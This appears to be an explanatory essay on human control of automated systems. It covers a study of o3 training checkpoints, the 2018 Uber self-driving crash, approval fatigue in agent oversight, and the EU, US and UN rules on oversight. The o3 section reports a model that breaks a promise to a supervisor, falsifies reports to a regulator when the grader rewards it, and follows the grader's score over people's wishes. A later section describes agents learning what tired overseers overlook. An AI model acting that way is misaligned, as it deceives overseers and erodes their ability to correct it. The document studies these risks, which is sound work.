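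1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which OpenAI's grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

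Suppose the model uses single quotation marks 80% of the time when it believes the grader likes them and users don't, and 30% of the time when it believes the reverse. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour, and it would be negative if the model followed the users instead. The researchers needed to give the parties opposing preferences because, in early trials, models had treated one party's preference as a clue to what the others wanted.

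They applied this method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, from a single run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On coding style questions with no right answer, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

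The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
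|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it might have done well on an ordinary honesty test.

Højmark and colleagues had tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party. The gap was also much larger, 86 points rather than 33, for a model that another organisation's training had taught to cheat on coding tests. But the trend over time comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. The results also don't show how o3 behaved after safety training, which these checkpoints lacked.

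The late checkpoint responded strongly to what it believed about the grader. Because developers choose the grader, this could be read as evidence that they have a great deal of control. But their influence would be unreliable wherever the grader was wrong or the model believed that nobody was grading it, because the model responded to the score and not, as developers want, to the reasons behind it. The method comes close to directly testing the tracking condition, since it sets two parties' wishes against each other and measures whose wishes the behaviour follows.

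### What Uber decided before the crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how much of the car's behaviour that night followed from earlier decisions.

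| Decision | Effect in the crash |
|---|---|
| The software assumed no pedestrian would aim to cross outside a crosswalk | It didn't forecast that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane |
| It discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object | It kept treating Herzberg as something new, with no record of movement |
| In an emergency it held off braking for one second, without alerting the driver | It used up one of the last 1.2 seconds |
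| It could brake no harder than 7 m/s² and build up braking no faster than 5 m/s³ | It couldn't stop in time once it recognised the danger |
| If braking within those limits couldn't prevent a crash, it only slowed gently and sounded an alarm | It didn't brake hard to soften the impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove | The car had no automatic backup |
| Since autumn 2017, one person had done the work of two | Nobody else was watching the road |

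Uber had reasons for these decisions. The one-second delay gave the software time to check for false alarms, which could otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. Having one person in each car let Uber test more cars.

The last six seconds went as follows:

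| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
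| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classed her as a bicycle, then forecast that it would continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the way, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and began the one-second delay | Looked up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown | |
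| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switched off because Vasquez took over | Turned the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Removing only the one-second delay, which seems the worst of Uber's decisions, would have helped little. If braking could build up at only 5 m/s³, it would have needed more than a second to reach the 7 m/s² limit. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The earlier failure to forecast her path mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software that accounted for people crossing anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and didn't hit her. In Volvo's simulations, its own emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

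Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. But the results suggest that Uber could have prevented the death by choosing differently in advance. In that sense, Uber had a good deal of control over what the car did.

### Who answered for it

Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records didn't support this. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

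It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, even though its checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

The NTSB, which doesn't assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

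In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family, and nobody who had chosen the car's settings ever faced charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

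Two ideas from the literature on responsibility bear on this outcome. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and influence its behaviour well enough.
2. The maker and the operator of a machine that learns may be unable to do this.
3. Therefore, nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

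The Uber crash is a weaker example of this gap than it seems. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But people wrote the rule that discarded her past positions, and they set the delay and the braking limits. They also knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks, because Uber trained its drivers to expect it. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

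Responsibility is harder to assign to individuals. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in that work. Perhaps no one in the division understood how all these decisions would combine. If so, the tracing condition was not met either, but that would be a management failure that could also have happened with software that used no machine learning.

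The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed the other idea, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that people who work with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers.

This describes Vasquez's position only in part. She couldn't change the settings, the car gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact, and her employer had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly. But she could have taken over at any moment, and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, so some of the blame was hers. Elish's idea fits the criminal case better, because only one person was convicted for a death that many people's decisions had contributed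 to. If responsibility should match ability and authority to control the system, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, Uber's share was larger than the prosecutions suggest.

### Does watching at run time help?

A person who watches a system while it runs might catch what its designers failed to foresee. Vasquez was supposed to do this. People overseeing AI agents have more time than someone overseeing a car, since an agent can wait for approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment.

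Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that this is enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who use AI agents. Someone who uses an agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After a while she approves requests without close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents often take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

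This could also affect how developers train later agents:

1. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim.
2. The developers treat her approvals as evidence of good work and use them in training.
3. The next version produces more plans of that kind.
4. Its overseers have even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but don't measure it. The o3 results make it more plausible, because they suggest that training can make a model do whatever earns a high score. If the score depends on a tired person's approval, a model could learn what that person tends to overlook.

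The paper proposes many remedies. An overseer could write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could rotate overseers between jobs and make sure that nobody reviews work she stands to benefit from. They could also plant errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer found 18 of 20 planted errors in her first week but only 11 of 20 three months later, her employer would have good evidence that her oversight had weakened. Such testing is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer might use the results to judge her performance.

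One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The reply is that explanations would help, but a tired person may not read them, and they may be wrong.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots for tasks such as writing essays, so it doesn't establish how quickly people get worse at supervising agents. The argument that oversight needs careful design is stronger, and Uber's changes after the crash support it. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert a driver who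 looks away for several seconds. It also gave the car more ability to brake on its own.

A person overseeing a system at run time can supply some of the control that shaping it in advance does not, if she has enough time, the right information and a real chance to intervene. Designers and employers have to arrange these conditions beforehand, so good run-time oversight depends partly on control by design.

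### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as ones that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, notice problems, stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, and override or stop it. Other articles require risk management, testing and suitable training data. They also require organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

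The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes military systems and mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether people can do it.

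Directive 3000.09 also covers both periods. It requires a legal review and tests before use, and during use an autonomous weapon must complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further human input. Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance on when an operator should override the weapon. They also note that, under the 2012 text, a senior official could waive the testing requirements and the safeguard during an attack in cases of "urgent military operational need". Only the legal review would then remain, so all the binding human control would come before use. A revision in January 2023 kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

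American policy on cars has put less weight on keeping a person involved. Firlej and Taeihagh describe federal guidance from 2018 that stopped assuming a vehicle's driver is human. The guidance treated safety drivers mainly as a backup during testing and left manufacturers to manage the risks through voluntary standards.

International rules for autonomous weapons are at a much earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

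| Rule | Before use | During use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies build in the means of oversight | People can override or stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Legal review, testing and trials | The weapon stops or asks for input if it can't act as intended | Issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided | Experts have two years to write a text |

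The experts will have to decide when humans must exercise control. A text that required human control without specifying when could permit Firlej and Taeihagh's Weapon A because a person set limits on its targets beforehand, even though nobody can stop it once it has picked a target. A text that required a chance to intervene during every attack would rule out Weapon A but might still allow Weapon B, whose operator has a veto but too little time to use it.
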